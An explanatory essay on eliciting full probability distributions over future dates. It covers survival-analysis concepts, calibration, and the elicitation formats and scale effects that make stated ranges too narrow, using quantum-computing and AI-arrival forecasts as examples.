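# Eliciting full probability distributions over future dates

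## What a distribution over dates contains

People who forecast when something will happen usually give a single year. A fuller forecast gives the probability that the event will have happened by each future year, and the probability that it will never happen. Eliciting such a forecast means getting it from a person by asking questions. The person who answers is called the assessor, and can be an expert, a trained forecaster or a layperson. Patients ask their doctors for forecasts of this kind when they want to know how long they have to live. Security specialists want them for when computers might be able to break current encryption, and several surveys have asked AI researchers for them about when machines will outperform people at every task.

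### Why a median year is too little

A large, reliable quantum computer could break some of the most widely used cryptosystems. Thieves can copy encrypted records today and keep them until such a machine can read them. If a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for ten years after that, a machine that arrives within fifteen years could expose records that still need to be secret. Mosca and Piani (2025), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 experts, whose answers put the chance of arrival at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The hospital needs the fifteen-year figure, while a clinic with the same replacement time but records that stay sensitive for only five years needs the ten-year figure, and neither can work out its risk from a median year alone.

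Two imaginary assessors, answering in 2026, both give a future event a 50% chance of happening by 2046. The first gives it a 10% chance by 2031 and 90% by 2076. The second is much more certain of the timing and gives 1% by 2031 and 99% by 2061. Each can pay $1 million for protection until 2031 against the event, which would otherwise cost them $20 million. Whatever the median, buying is worthwhile if the probability of the event by 2031 exceeds the price divided by the loss, which is 5% here. The first assessor should therefore buy, because her expected loss by 2031 is $2 million, while the second should not, because his is only $0.2 million.

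The early part of the curve matters just as much for projects that take time to have an effect. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the reasoning to transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ord's median date for its arrival is 2038. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. If a late book is worth nothing, this chance reduces the expected value of writing one by a modest 20%. Someone with the same median but a much narrower curve would reduce it by almost nothing.

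### The curve and its parts

Write T for the date of the event. The cumulative distribution F gives the probability that the event has happened by year t:

F(t) = Pr(T ≤ t)

The assessor's three answers are points on this curve: F(2031) = 0.10, F(2046) = 0.50 and F(2076) = 0.90. Medical statisticians often work instead with the survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), which is the probability that the event has not happened by date t.

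The p quantile is the year at which the curve F(t) reaches p. The 50% quantile is the median. The assessor's 80% range runs from her 10% quantile, 2031, to her 90% quantile, 2076.

The density f(t) is the slope of the cumulative curve, or roughly how much probability falls on each year. For the assessor, it averages 2 percentage points a year up to 2031, 2.7 points between 2031 and 2046, and 1.3 points from 2046 to 2076. The density peaks at the mode, the single most likely year, which can come well before the median on a lopsided curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a distribution for the arrival of AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly all mental work. According to the Forethought essay, his density peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median is 2030 and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some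 point after 2050, so neither the mode nor the median alone shows how unsure he is.

The yearly hazard is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton, defines the hazard at an instant and shows that it equals the density divided by the survival function, f(t)/S(t). For whole years the formula is:

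h(t) = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] / [1 − F(t − 1)]

The denominator shrinks as the years pass, so the hazard can rise while the density falls. Breheny, in *Introduction; The nature of time-to-event data*, gives the example that 70 is a much more common age of death than 100, but a person of 100 is more likely to die within the next year than a person of 70. The imaginary assessor's answers follow the same pattern. If the hazard is constant within each period, it is about 2.1% a year up to 2031, 3.8% from 2031 to 2046, and 5.2% from 2046 to 2076, even though the average density in the last period is half that of the period before. A single constant hazard with the same median would be 3.4% a year, which would give a 16% chance of the event by 2031 and 82% by 2076. Her answers therefore imply, though she may never have put it into words, that the event becomes more likely per year the longer it goes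 without happening.

A forecast also has to change as time passes without the event. Breheny notes that in England in 1841, life expectancy at birth was 40 years, but a child who reached age 3 could expect to live to 53, and a person who reached 40 could expect to live to 67. If the five years to 2031 pass without the event and the assessor learns nothing else, she must remove the 10% she assigned to those years and scale up the rest. Her probability that the event happens by 2046 falls from 50% to 40/90, or 44%, and her median moves a little past 2046.

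### How dates differ from other quantities

A probability distribution over the date of a future event has a hard lower limit at today and no upper limit. A typical curve therefore rises fairly steeply at first, then trails off over decades or centuries. This long tail makes the mean a poor summary. Breheny gives the example of a liver-transplant patient who has already survived for decades. Whether she dies at 80, 90 or 110 changes her group's mean survival time but not the median.

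Some events never happen. Rodríguez mentions people who stay single for life and people happy enough in their jobs that they never leave. F then levels off below 1, and the gap, S(∞), is the probability that the event never happens. The density integrates to less than 1 and the mean date does not exist, but a median still exists if F reaches 50%. Among only the cases in which the event happens, the curve becomes F(t) / [1 − S(∞)]. Rodríguez warns that analysts must specify whether they are using this conditional curve or the original one.

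The choice matters for the imaginary assessor because her three answers cover only 90% of the probability, up to 2076. The other 10% could mean that the event will come later or that it will never come. If she means later, her median is 2046 in either version. If she means never, her median for the cases where the event does come is the year her original curve reaches 45%, about 2044. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) calls the code-breaking computer a matter of "when" rather than "if", and an assessor who agrees will put next to nothing on "never". For other events the probability of "never" may be large, and how much of it assessors report depends partly on the wording of the question.

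Finally, the true date is unknown until the event happens. An event that has not happened by the time of checking is censored, meaning that the checker knows only a lower limit on its date. Censoring is common even in medicine, where the events are frequent and the waits fairly short. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) uses eight sets of patient records in which between 17% and 86% of the patients were censored, for example because they outlived the study or dropped out of it. Discarding such cases would be a mistake, since a patient who is alive twenty years after a transplant provides a good deal of information about survival. The same applies to a forecast of an event that has not happened after twenty years.

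### What makes an answer complete and coherent

Three points do not determine the curve between or beyond them. An analyst can fill the gaps by fitting a smooth curve as closely as possible to the answers. For the imaginary assessor, one such curve gives about 23% by 2036, 49% by 2046 and 82% by 2066. It misses her stated median by a percentage point because simple curves seldom pass exactly through every answer.

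| Year | Years from 2026 | Assessor's own answer | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5 | 10% | – |
| 2036 | 10 | – | 23% |
| 2046 | 20 | 50% | 49% |
| 2066 | 40 | – | 82% |
| 2076 | 50 | 90% | – |

An event that has happened by 2036 has also happened by 2046, so the probability that it has happened by a given year can stay level or rise for later years but cannot fall. If an assessor gives 30% for 2036 and 25% for 2046, the two answers contradict each other, and no cumulative distribution fits both.

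The answer also needs a tail that separates "after the last date" from "never", because otherwise nobody can compute the chance that the event ever happens. The imaginary assessor could split her last 10% into, say, 6% for "after 2076" and 4% for "never". Together with her 10% up to 2031, 40% from 2031 to 2046, and 40% from 2046 to 2076, these add up to 100%.

The curve must also be the same however the question is asked. A fixed-probability question gives a probability and asks for the year, as in "By which year is there a 50% chance?" A fixed-year question gives the year and asks for the probability. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, a review of elicitation methods, describe both as ways to get points on a distribution. An interval-weight question asks how much probability belongs to each of several intervals, and adding up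 those weights, starting with the earliest interval, gives points on the same cumulative curve. So an assessor who names 2046 as her 50% year must also answer 50% when asked for the probability by 2046. Real assessors often fail this test. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, put fixed-probability and fixed-year questions to machine-learning researchers and found that the respondents did not treat the two as logically equivalent.

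### Calibration and information

A coherent assessor can still be wrong. An assessor is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. To check whole curves, the checker takes each event that has happened and looks up the probability the assessor had given for its happening by that date. Over many events these values should spread evenly, with about a tenth of them between 0 and 10%, a tenth between 10% and 20%, and so on. Haider and colleagues call this property D-calibration. In their data on 2,402 cancer patients from Northern Alberta, a test found no significant departure from an even spread for one statistical model's predictions.

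The check needs many events. Haider and colleagues point out that testing one patient's curve directly would require watching a thousand identical copies of the patient, so they pool different patients, each with a separate curve. A single event can't test the imaginary assessor's forecast either. She gave her event a chance of 10% or less of happening by 2030, but it could still happen that year even if her forecast was sound. An observer would need her record on other events to know whether to be surprised. Even a good record at one horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy at another, since a forecaster can be calibrated for the next five years and badly off for the next fifty.

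A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual case. Haider and colleagues show a survival curve for 128 patients with stage-4 stomach cancer, half of whom lived at least 11 months. A doctor who gave this curve to every new patient would be calibrated if the new patients resembled the old ones. A model that also used facts such as age and blood tests predicted a median survival of 20.2 months for one patient and 2.6 months for another, and both died close to those times. Two patients chosen as an illustration prove little about the model, but they show that the doctor's curve leaves out differences between patients.

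In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery define sharpness as the concentration of a forecast, regardless of what happens. They simulated 10,000 rounds of something like weather forecasting. An ideal forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere and adjusted each forecast to it, while a "climatological" forecaster issued the same long-run distribution every time. Outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles of both forecasters' distributions, but the ideal forecaster's ranges were about 30% narrower. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes this kind of difference purely to the information behind the forecasts. An even spread can also conceal errors. One simulated forecaster picked at random among three faulty forecasts each round, and the faults cancelled out almost completely in the overall check.

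Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. They rank forecasters on both sharpness and calibration using proper scoring rules, under which assessors get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For dates, the counterpart of the climatological forecaster would be an assessor who gave every proposed technology the same curve, based on how long earlier technologies took to arrive. Her probabilities might match the frequencies very well over a long career, but they wouldn't help a hospital decide which of two threats to prepare for first, because both would have the same curve.

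## Asking for years, probabilities or weights on intervals

*A blueprint of ELI* (Van Lenthe, 1993) drew on reviews that had found that different elicitation techniques produce different distributions. A coherent assessor would give the same distribution whether she was asked for years at fixed probabilities, probabilities at fixed years or weights on intervals, or drew the curve herself. Because the technique can change the answer, readers of a published distribution need to know how the interviewer asked for it.

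### How each format works

Bisection repeatedly splits the range of years into two equally likely parts. The interviewer first asks for the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the imaginary assessor says 2046. He then asks her to suppose that the event happens by 2046 and to split that period in the same way. She says 2037, which is her 25% quantile. Supposing instead that the event has not happened by 2046, she says 2060, her 75% quantile. (Her answers beyond the original three come from the smooth curve in the previous section, rounded to whole years.) Bisection is attractive because she only has to judge even chances. But each answer builds on the ones before it, so a careless median shifts all the rest, and the tails come last. After three rounds her outermost years are 2032 and 2072, with 12.5% of the probability beyond each. She needs seven rounds to reach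 a year before which she gives the event less than a 1% chance.

Halving can fail at the far end of the distribution. Suppose she gives 4% to "never", as in the split suggested earlier. After four rounds, 6.25% of her probability lies beyond the last year she has named, and "never" makes up more than half of it. No year divides that 6.25% equally, so she cannot answer the next question.

For fixed-probability questions, Van Lenthe gives 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 99% as the usual set of probabilities. The imaginary assessor originally answered three such questions, for 10%, 50% and 90%. Many people have little sense of what a 10% chance means, so some interviewers use a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size shows the probability. Falconer and colleagues describe the procedure. The interviewer colours 10% of the disc grey and asks the assessor whether she would rather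 win a prize if the wheel stops on grey or win the same prize if the event happens by 2040. She chooses the event, because she thinks it has about a one-in-three chance of happening by then. He changes the year to 2028, and she prefers the wheel. They continue until she cannot choose between the two, which happens at 2031.

The same wheel works for fixed-year questions. The interviewer keeps the year at 2036 and changes the size of the grey sector. When grey covers half the disc she bets on the wheel, when it covers a tenth she bets on the event, and at about 23% she has no preference. The interviewer can also skip the wheel and ask her for the probability that the event happens by 2036. Van Lenthe calls such questions direct and choices between bets indirect. Direct questions are quicker and less expensive, but they are hard for people without statistical training, who need hardly any statistics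 to choose between bets.

Falconer and colleagues also describe bets with unequal stakes. A bet on the event wins $A if it happens by the given year and loses $B if it does not, and a bet against the event has the opposite results. If p is her probability that the event happens by that year, a bet on it is worth Ap − B(1 − p) to her on average, and a bet against it is worth the same amount with the sign reversed. She therefore bets on the event only if

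p ≥ B / (A + B)

With A at $300 and B at $100, the threshold is 25%. The imaginary assessor puts the event's chance at 23% for 2036, so she would bet against it, and at 29% for 2038, so she would bet on it. These two choices place her 25% quantile between those years. Eliciting a whole curve would take many such bets, and Falconer and colleagues warn that the assessor may tire. They suggest using a few bets to check probabilities she has already stated directly.

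Methods that rely on bets are harder to use for dates. A bet on a probability wheel can pay out this afternoon, while a bet on 2046 may take twenty years to pay out, so an impatient assessor might choose the wheel even if she thinks the event is more likely than a win on the wheel. The interviewer has to stipulate that both prizes arrive on the same day.

For an interval-weight question, the interviewer divides the future into bins beforehand. SHELF, a protocol for interviewing experts, includes a version called the roulette method, in which the assessor places chips in the bins. Suppose there are five bins of a decade each, from 2026 to 2076, and a sixth for everything later, including "never". The assessor has 20 chips, each worth 5%, and distributes them like this:

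| Bin | Chips | Probability in the bin | Probability by the end of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2036 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 2036–2046 | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 2046–2056 | 4 | 20% | 70% |
| 2056–2066 | 2 | 10% | 80% |
| 2066–2076 | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2076 or never | 2 | 10% | – |

The chips reproduce her median and her 90% year, and she can see the shape of her forecast and move chips around until it looks right. However, her 10% chance by 2031 is no longer visible, because it falls within the first bin. She also can't express a 1% chance, because the smallest amount she can place is 5%. The SHELF software fits a smooth curve to the answers and displays it immediately. According to Falconer and colleagues, this kind of feedback has proved helpful, presumably because assessors can still change their answers when they disagree with what those answers imply.

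On a public forecasting platform such as Metaculus, the forecaster shapes a whole density along an axis that the question's author has set, and she can revise it as often as she likes until the outcome is known. Van Lenthe proposed an unusual alternative, a computer program called ELI that hides the density and instead shows the forecaster the score she would receive for every possible outcome. She then picks the curve of scores she prefers. In one example about an unknown proportion, she would score 1.3 if the true value were 0.55, 0 if it were 0.43, and −3.2 if it were 0.85. Because ELI uses a proper scoring rule, her choice reveals her distribution even if she doesn't know what a density is.

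All these formats leave gaps in the tails. After three fixed-probability questions, the imaginary assessor's 10% before 2031 could fall almost entirely in 2030 or begin next month, and the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to buy protection for this year only. If she gave 15% to "never", there would be no year by which the event had a 90% chance of happening, and an interviewer who insisted on one would get a false answer. Fixed-year questions fail when the years don't suit the assessor. Someone who is sure that the event will come between 2027 and 2030 would answer nearly 100% for 2036, 2046 and 2066, and the interviewer would learn nothing about the only years in doubt. A drawn curve has tails, but they may come more from the software's formula than from the forecaster's judgment. In every format, the obvious repair is to ask separately for the probabilities of a very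 early date and of "never".

### Which format people answer better

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that compared two ways of eliciting distributions over continuous quantities. In the fixed-probability method, participants found values of the quantity by comparing them with a wheel whose sector did not change. In the fixed-value method, they gave probabilities for set values. The fixed-value method had a slight but consistent advantage. Its answers were more often monotonic (the stated probability did not fall as the value rose) and gave more accurate and more precise estimates of the quantiles. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. For forecasts of dates, this would favour asking "How likely is it by 2046?" over "By which year is it 50% likely?", though differences this small could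 easily disappear with other participants or questions.

Researchers had been comparing formats for decades by then. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared techniques in 1978, and Hora, Hora and Dodd compared bisection with fixed-value questions in 1992. Citing the 1978 study among others, Van Lenthe called the results contradictory and concluded that no existing technique was reliable, valid and practical enough. The one firm finding was that people who answer fixed-probability questions state ranges that are far too narrow (see the next section).

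More recent work gives a reason to prefer fixed probabilities for at least one purpose, testing forecasting skill. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the formats as tests of this skill in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024). They recruited 1,147 people online to forecast continuous quantities in five surveys. One question was about the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian rouble on May 31, 2024. In the bin format, participants divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". In the quantile format, they were given five percentages (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%) and, for each, entered a value that the outcome had that chance of equalling or falling below. The study used 36 questions in both formats.

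Scores from quantile answers identified good forecasters much better than scores from bins did. Zhu and colleagues grouped the questions in sets of six and calculated Cronbach's alpha for each set, which is close to 1 if the same people forecast well across the questions and close to 0 if they do not. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantile answers and from 0.06 to 0.56 for bins. The correlation between people's scores in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 for quantile answers and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth surveys for quantile answers, compared with 17% for bins.

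Zhu and colleagues used simulated forecasters to find out why. When the outcome is close to what everyone expected, the range of possible bin scores is narrow, so skilled and unskilled forecasters score similarly. When the outcome is a surprise, the only forecasters with a perfect score are poor ones who put extreme probabilities in an unlikely bin and got lucky. Bins also lose information by grouping different forecasts together. In the rouble question, someone who expected a rate of 96 and someone who expected 400 could both put all their probability in the top bin, "greater than or equal to 95", and receive identical scores. In the quantile format they would have to write down 96 and 400. A bin labelled "after 2076" would likewise give forecasts of 2080 and 2500 the same score.

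Yet people also made more mistakes with quantiles. Some participants entered five values that did not rise from the 5% box to the 95% box, so no cumulative distribution could fit them. Some wrote the values in reverse order, and others entered values that rose towards the middle and then fell, like a bell curve. The imaginary assessor's correct entries would be roughly 2029, 2037, 2046, 2060 and 2087. If she misread the question as asking for the chance that the event comes in that year or later, she would enter them backwards. Participants who entered a bell shape may have been trying to describe a density that peaks at the middle box.

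Both results can be true, because a test is reliable if it ranks people in a similar order each time, even if many of them find it difficult. Some of the errors may raise the reliability. A participant who misreads the quantile question in the first survey will probably misread it again in the fifth and score badly both times, so the scores could partly measure whether people understood the instructions. Such scores would still help a tournament organiser pick reliable forecasters, but they wouldn't help someone who surveys 26 experts once and wants to know what each of them believes.

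The organiser of such a survey can have the software reject years entered out of order and display the curve that the answers imply. The order check won't catch every misunderstanding, since a confused respondent can still enter five rising years. Zhu and colleagues recommend the quantile format mainly for finding talented forecasters, and say that the way of asking and the interface need improvement.

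### How the scale shapes the answer

Bins avoid some of the confusion that quantile questions cause, but somebody has to choose them. Central banks have a practical interest in how much this choice matters, because many of them ask households how likely various rates of inflation are. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, took the question that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses in its consumer survey and varied only the bins. The original scale has ten, centred on zero. Eight of them cover the range from −12% to 12%, and the two at the ends are open, for anything lower or higher. In December 2021, when US inflation was 7.2%, 1,301 Americans each saw one of thirteen versions. These are the average results for the original and eight of the others, with uncertainty measured as the standard deviation of each person's stated distribution:

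| Version of the scale | Range of the closed bins | Mean forecast | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved down 12 points | −24% to 0% | −0.32% | 3.78 |
| Moved down 4 points | −16% to 8% | 4.31% | 3.30 |
| Original | −12% to 12% | 5.56% | 3.08 |
| Moved up 4 points | −8% to 16% | 6.59% | 3.38 |
| Moved up 12 points | 0% to 24% | 8.15% | 3.54 |
| A quarter as wide | −3% to 3% | 2.61% | 1.07 |
| Half as wide | −6% to 6% | 4.55% | 1.84 |
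| Twice as wide | −24% to 24% | 6.23% | 6.08 |
| Four times as wide | −48% to 48% | 10.98% | 8.85 |

The lowest mean needs some caution. On the scale that had moved down 12 points, the open bin at the top was the only one for inflation, so an analyst must assume how far above zero it extends. The scale that was a quarter as wide has the same problem. But the average probability that people gave to falling prices doesn't depend on such an assumption, and it also shifted, from 9% on the original scale to 36% on the scale that had moved down 12 points and 3% on the one that had moved up 12.

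The uncertainty changed because people filled about six bins on average, whatever the width, so wider bins gave wider distributions. If they had adjusted, someone who expected inflation between 0% and 8% would have used three bins on the original scale, two when the bins were twice as wide, and one when they were four times as wide. Becker and colleagues cite a related finding by Glas and Hartmann that professional forecasters used only slightly more bins when the bins became half as wide, so their stated uncertainty fell noticeably.

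Splitting a range into more bins also raised the probability people assigned to it. When the scale had four extra bins near its centre, the average probability of inflation between −2% and 2% rose from 13% to 20%. The German central bank tested this scale, and the one shifted up 4 points, in its June 2022 household survey. The 4,094 respondents reacted much as the Americans had, and the extra bins raised the probability of the same range from 5.7% to 8.8%. Falconer and colleagues describe a tendency to spread probability evenly over the available categories, which would have this effect. Becker and colleagues found little evidence that better education or more financial knowledge made people less susceptible to the choice of bins.

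They consider two explanations. People may be drawn to the middle of any scale and fill in bins without paying much attention to the numbers on them. Or they may sensibly assume that a central bank would put plausible values in the middle, and treat the scale as information. The second explanation fits the fact that moving the scale down 12 points had a larger effect than moving it up 12, since the lower scale was further from what people already believed. But if respondents had learned something from the scale, it should also have affected the single best guess for inflation they gave right after filling in the bins. Moving the scale had no significant effect on that guess. This suggests that much of the distortion came from how people filled in the bins and that their opinions about inflation had hardly changed.

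Sliders can have the same effect on people with professional knowledge of the subject. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked 106 people, mostly faculty, doctoral students and other researchers, to predict the results of three field experiments on health, education and poverty. Some slider users could choose effects between −0.5 and 0.5 standard deviations, and others between −1 and 1. The average prediction was 0.12 on the short slider and 0.21 on the long one. The whole distribution of answers was higher on the long slider, and only one person who used the short slider chose 0.5, so it had not simply cut off the high predictions. Three other features made no difference on average: the size of the effect in a worked example, the choice of units, and whether people typed a number or used a slider.

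The spacing of the axis may matter as well as its length. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 year to 10 is as long as the step from 10 years to 100. Suppose the imaginary assessor draws a symmetric hump centred on 2046, 20 years from now, with a 10% chance by 2031, 5 years from now. On an ordinary axis, symmetry puts her 90% year in 2061, 15 years after her median. On a logarithmic axis, it puts her 90% year in 2106, four times as far away as her median, because her 10% year is a quarter as far away. She had 2076 in mind, and to get it on either axis she would have to notice the problem and skew the curve by hand.

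In the summer of 2022, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues collected 1,275 forecasts of how far mpox would spread from 442 Metaculus users (*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, 2024). Some of the questions used a logarithmic scale for the number of cases. Curves that looked reasonable on that scale had very long upper tails when converted to ordinary numbers, and McAndrew and colleagues suspect that many forecasters did not intend this.

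Even so, forecasts on the logarithmic scale tended to score better. Most forecasters underestimated the outbreak, so a long upper tail, intended or not, was more likely to include the true number. A long tail would have lowered scores in an outbreak that died down quickly, so this result doesn't make logarithmic scales better in general. McAndrew and colleagues also didn't assign the scales at random. Each question had its own scale, and forecasters may have been better at the questions that used a logarithmic one.

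The platform also prevented forecasters from giving any outcome a probability of zero. A week before the deadline, Canada had reported 260 cases, and the total could not fall. Yet the combined forecast gave a 10% chance to a total of 38 or fewer. When forecasting a date, the equivalent mistake is to leave probability on months that have passed without the event.

None of these experiments involved forecasts of a date, but there is no obvious reason why such forecasts would be unaffected. A questionnaire with the bins "before 2030", "2030–2035", "2035–2040", "2040–2050" and "after 2050" will probably produce earlier and narrower forecasts than one with twenty-year bins running to 2126. If respondents spread their probability over about six bins regardless of width, their forecasts will span 30 years with five-year bins and 120 years with twenty-year bins. A designer might split the next decade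 into single years because the near future matters most for planning, but this would probably raise the total probability that people give to that decade. The years listed in a fixed-year question might have a similar effect, because respondents could take them as a hint about when experts expect the event.

Repeating a survey with the same list does not solve the problem. Becker and colleagues show that the pull towards the middle of the scale depends on how far the respondent's belief is from the middle, and that it reverses direction when the belief crosses the middle. Suppose the middle of the list is 2050 and respondents change their minds from 2070 to 2040. The list makes their first answers too early and their second answers too late, so the survey will understate the change. If the organisers replace the list because too many answers fall in the open bin, the old and new results are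 no longer comparable. Becker and colleagues suggest giving some respondents the old list and others the new one for a while, which would at least allow an estimate of the difference.

They also suggest bins of equal width and a personal scale for each respondent, centred on their own best guess. Turkey's central bank already does this in its survey of expectations. The imaginary assessor would first say 2046 and then see bins on either side of that year, while a colleague who expects the event in 2035 would see bins centred on 2035. A personal scale removes the pull towards somebody else's midpoint, but someone must still choose the width of the bins, which can affect how uncertain people appear. Dates add another problem, because a scale centred on 2046 can extend only twenty years towards the present but has no limit in the other direction.

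### Best guesses with unequal penalties

In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2020) elicit several quantiles without using bins or asking for probabilities. They ask people to estimate the same quantity more than once, and change the penalties for guessing too high or too low. The method draws on a familiar habit, since people are used to giving single estimates and already adjust them to the consequences of being wrong. For example, someone who thinks a job will take about ten days might promise it in twelve if delays are expensive.

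In the case of a date, let x be the year that the assessor names and y the year in which the event happens. She starts with an endowment e and loses a for every year by which her answer is too early, or b for every year by which it is too late:

score = e − a(y − x) if x ≤ y

score = e − b(x − y) if x > y

To find her best answer, consider what happens if she names a year slightly later. With probability F(x), the event will already have happened by x, and the delay costs her b for each extra year. With probability 1 − F(x), the event is still to come, and the delay saves her a. She has no reason to move in either direction when the two balance:

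b F(x) = a [1 − F(x)], or F(x) = a / (a + b)

Equal penalties therefore give her median, 2046. If the penalty per year is nine times larger for answering too late than for answering too early, a/(a + b) is 1/10 and her best answer is 2031. Moving that answer one year later has a 10% chance of adding 9 penalty points and a 90% chance of removing 1, so the average penalty stays the same. With the penalties reversed, her best answer is 2076. These answers give the same three points on her distribution as before, without asking her about percentages.

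Eyting and Schmidt let the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. If they had paid it out in money, participants who dislike risk would have named values too far apart, to avoid large losses. Participants can't lose more than the endowment, so those who expect to have lost all of it beyond a certain distance have no reason to care about the tails. As a rule of thumb, Eyting and Schmidt recommend an endowment at least as large as the participant's middle 50% range, with the penalties scaled to 1. For the imaginary assessor, that range is 23 years, from 2037 to 2060, but the interviewer would have to know this roughly in advance. A survey about distant dates would also have to use hypothetical penalties, because an ordinary study ends too early to settle a prize that depends on the 2070s.

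Eyting and Schmidt tested the method in a laboratory in Frankfurt, where 282 students estimated five things: the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen, a random number, the number on a ball from an urn, and a past temperature in the city. About half gave three guesses under different penalties, designed to reveal the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The others gave probabilities for four bins. Everyone then received information about the answer, weak for some and strong for others, and answered again.

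Neither method was consistently better. The bins did better for the dots, probably because they gave people a rough idea of the right number. For the other four tasks, the guesses were at least as accurate as the bin answers once participants had more information. Strong information improved the guesses more than it improved the bin answers, and the difference was significant for the median and the 75% quantile. Eyting and Schmidt suspect that people with good information of their own gain nothing from the bins and may be misled by them. After the second round, each participant could choose whether to pay a set number of credits for an uncertain payment equal to the true value. Among participants with strong information, those who had given guesses made decisions consistent with their stated distribution 5 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had used bins.

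A separate experiment supported this suspicion about the bins. Another 45 people estimated the number of dots on a screen showing 225. Raising the bin boundaries by 50 dots raised the average estimate by 40. Halving the bins' width reduced the standard deviation of the stated distributions by about 11 dots, from about 14. Some of that reduction may come from the calculation, which placed each bin's probability at its midpoint, but the result agrees with what Becker and colleagues found for inflation.

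Participants who gave guesses completed their first attempt 25% faster than those who used bins, who took 96 seconds on average. By the last attempt, the difference had shrunk to 11% and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours guesses, because they required three entries and the bins required four. Participants who gave guesses also reported feeling less insecure and more content afterwards, which could matter if a survey's organisers want busy experts to return each year.

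Three guesses give three points on the curve, as do probabilities for four bins. But the guesses fall where the assessor's own probability lies, whereas the interviewer sets the bins according to where they expect it to be. Someone convinced that the event will happen before 2030 would name three years in the late 2020s, which would be far more useful than a 100% in the bin for 2026–2036.

The tails remain a weakness, because guesses for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles leave half the probability outside the range of years named. Eyting and Schmidt prove that increasingly lopsided penalties can bring the answers as close as the interviewer likes to the earliest and latest dates the assessor thinks possible. But an event that may never happen has no latest date. If the penalties were designed to elicit the 90% quantile and the endowment were unlimited, an assessor who gives 15% to "never" would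 always gain by naming a later year. The interviewer therefore still has to ask about "never" separately.

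## Why stated ranges are too narrow

A range that someone is 90% sure contains the answer may contain it only half the time. Psychologists call this overprecision. They measure it by comparing the stated confidence with the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If someone's 80% ranges have a hit rate of 50%, the overprecision is 30 percentage points. An assessor who makes this mistake with dates puts too little probability on very early and very late years.

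Even a perfectly calibrated assessor who gives ten 90% ranges has a 7% chance of missing on three or more. Researchers therefore pool answers from many people to many questions, and they mostly ask about things they can look up, such as the weight of a Boeing 787 or the year of Mozart's birth.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa were among the first to study the problem, in the 1960s. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) quotes the plea Alpert and Raiffa made after too few of their subjects' ranges contained the true value: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a quantile.) Half a century later, *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) found that 110 students in Turin gave 90% ranges that missed the truth 50% of the time on questions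 about the environment and general knowledge. Experts also give ranges that are too narrow in their own fields.

People may give ranges that are too narrow because they start from their best guess, move outwards and stop too soon. They may also prefer a narrow range because it is more useful to the listener. Someone who predicts an event "between next year and 2200" will seldom be wrong, but that answer is little help for planning. Or they may hold too few relevant facts in mind at once to see how much the answer could vary. Ferretti and colleagues consider the evidence for all three explanations weak. The best clues come from experiments that change how people are asked for a range.

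### Asking for each limit separately

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) compared three ways of asking for an 80% range. The first was a single question about both ends. The second asked separately for a value that the truth had a 90% chance of being above and a value that it had a 90% chance of being below. The third also asked for the median. A coherent assessor would give the same limits each time, so the imaginary assessor would always say 2031 and 2076. Yet overconfidence ranged from about 40 percentage points with the first method to under 20 with the third.

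The usual explanation is that each question makes people search their memory again. Someone asked for a single range can think of one date, such as 2046, and add a margin on both sides. If the interviewer asks only about the early limit, the person has to think about what could make the event happen soon, such as a breakthrough or a sudden increase in funding. The question about the late limit then makes them think about what could delay it.

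The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) call it modest in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, and they did not find it in one of their own experiments. They asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to predict the city's high temperature one month later. The ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time whether people gave a 90% range directly or gave the 5% and 95% quantiles separately, although the separate quantiles produced wider ranges (33°F on average, instead of 24°F). Each person answered in every format, in random order, so thinking about one format may have affected the answers in the others.

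### Producing a range and judging one

People are less overprecise when they judge a range than when they produce one. Haran and colleagues describe research in which some participants produced ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. Other participants then estimated how likely those ranges were to contain it, and their estimates were below 90%.

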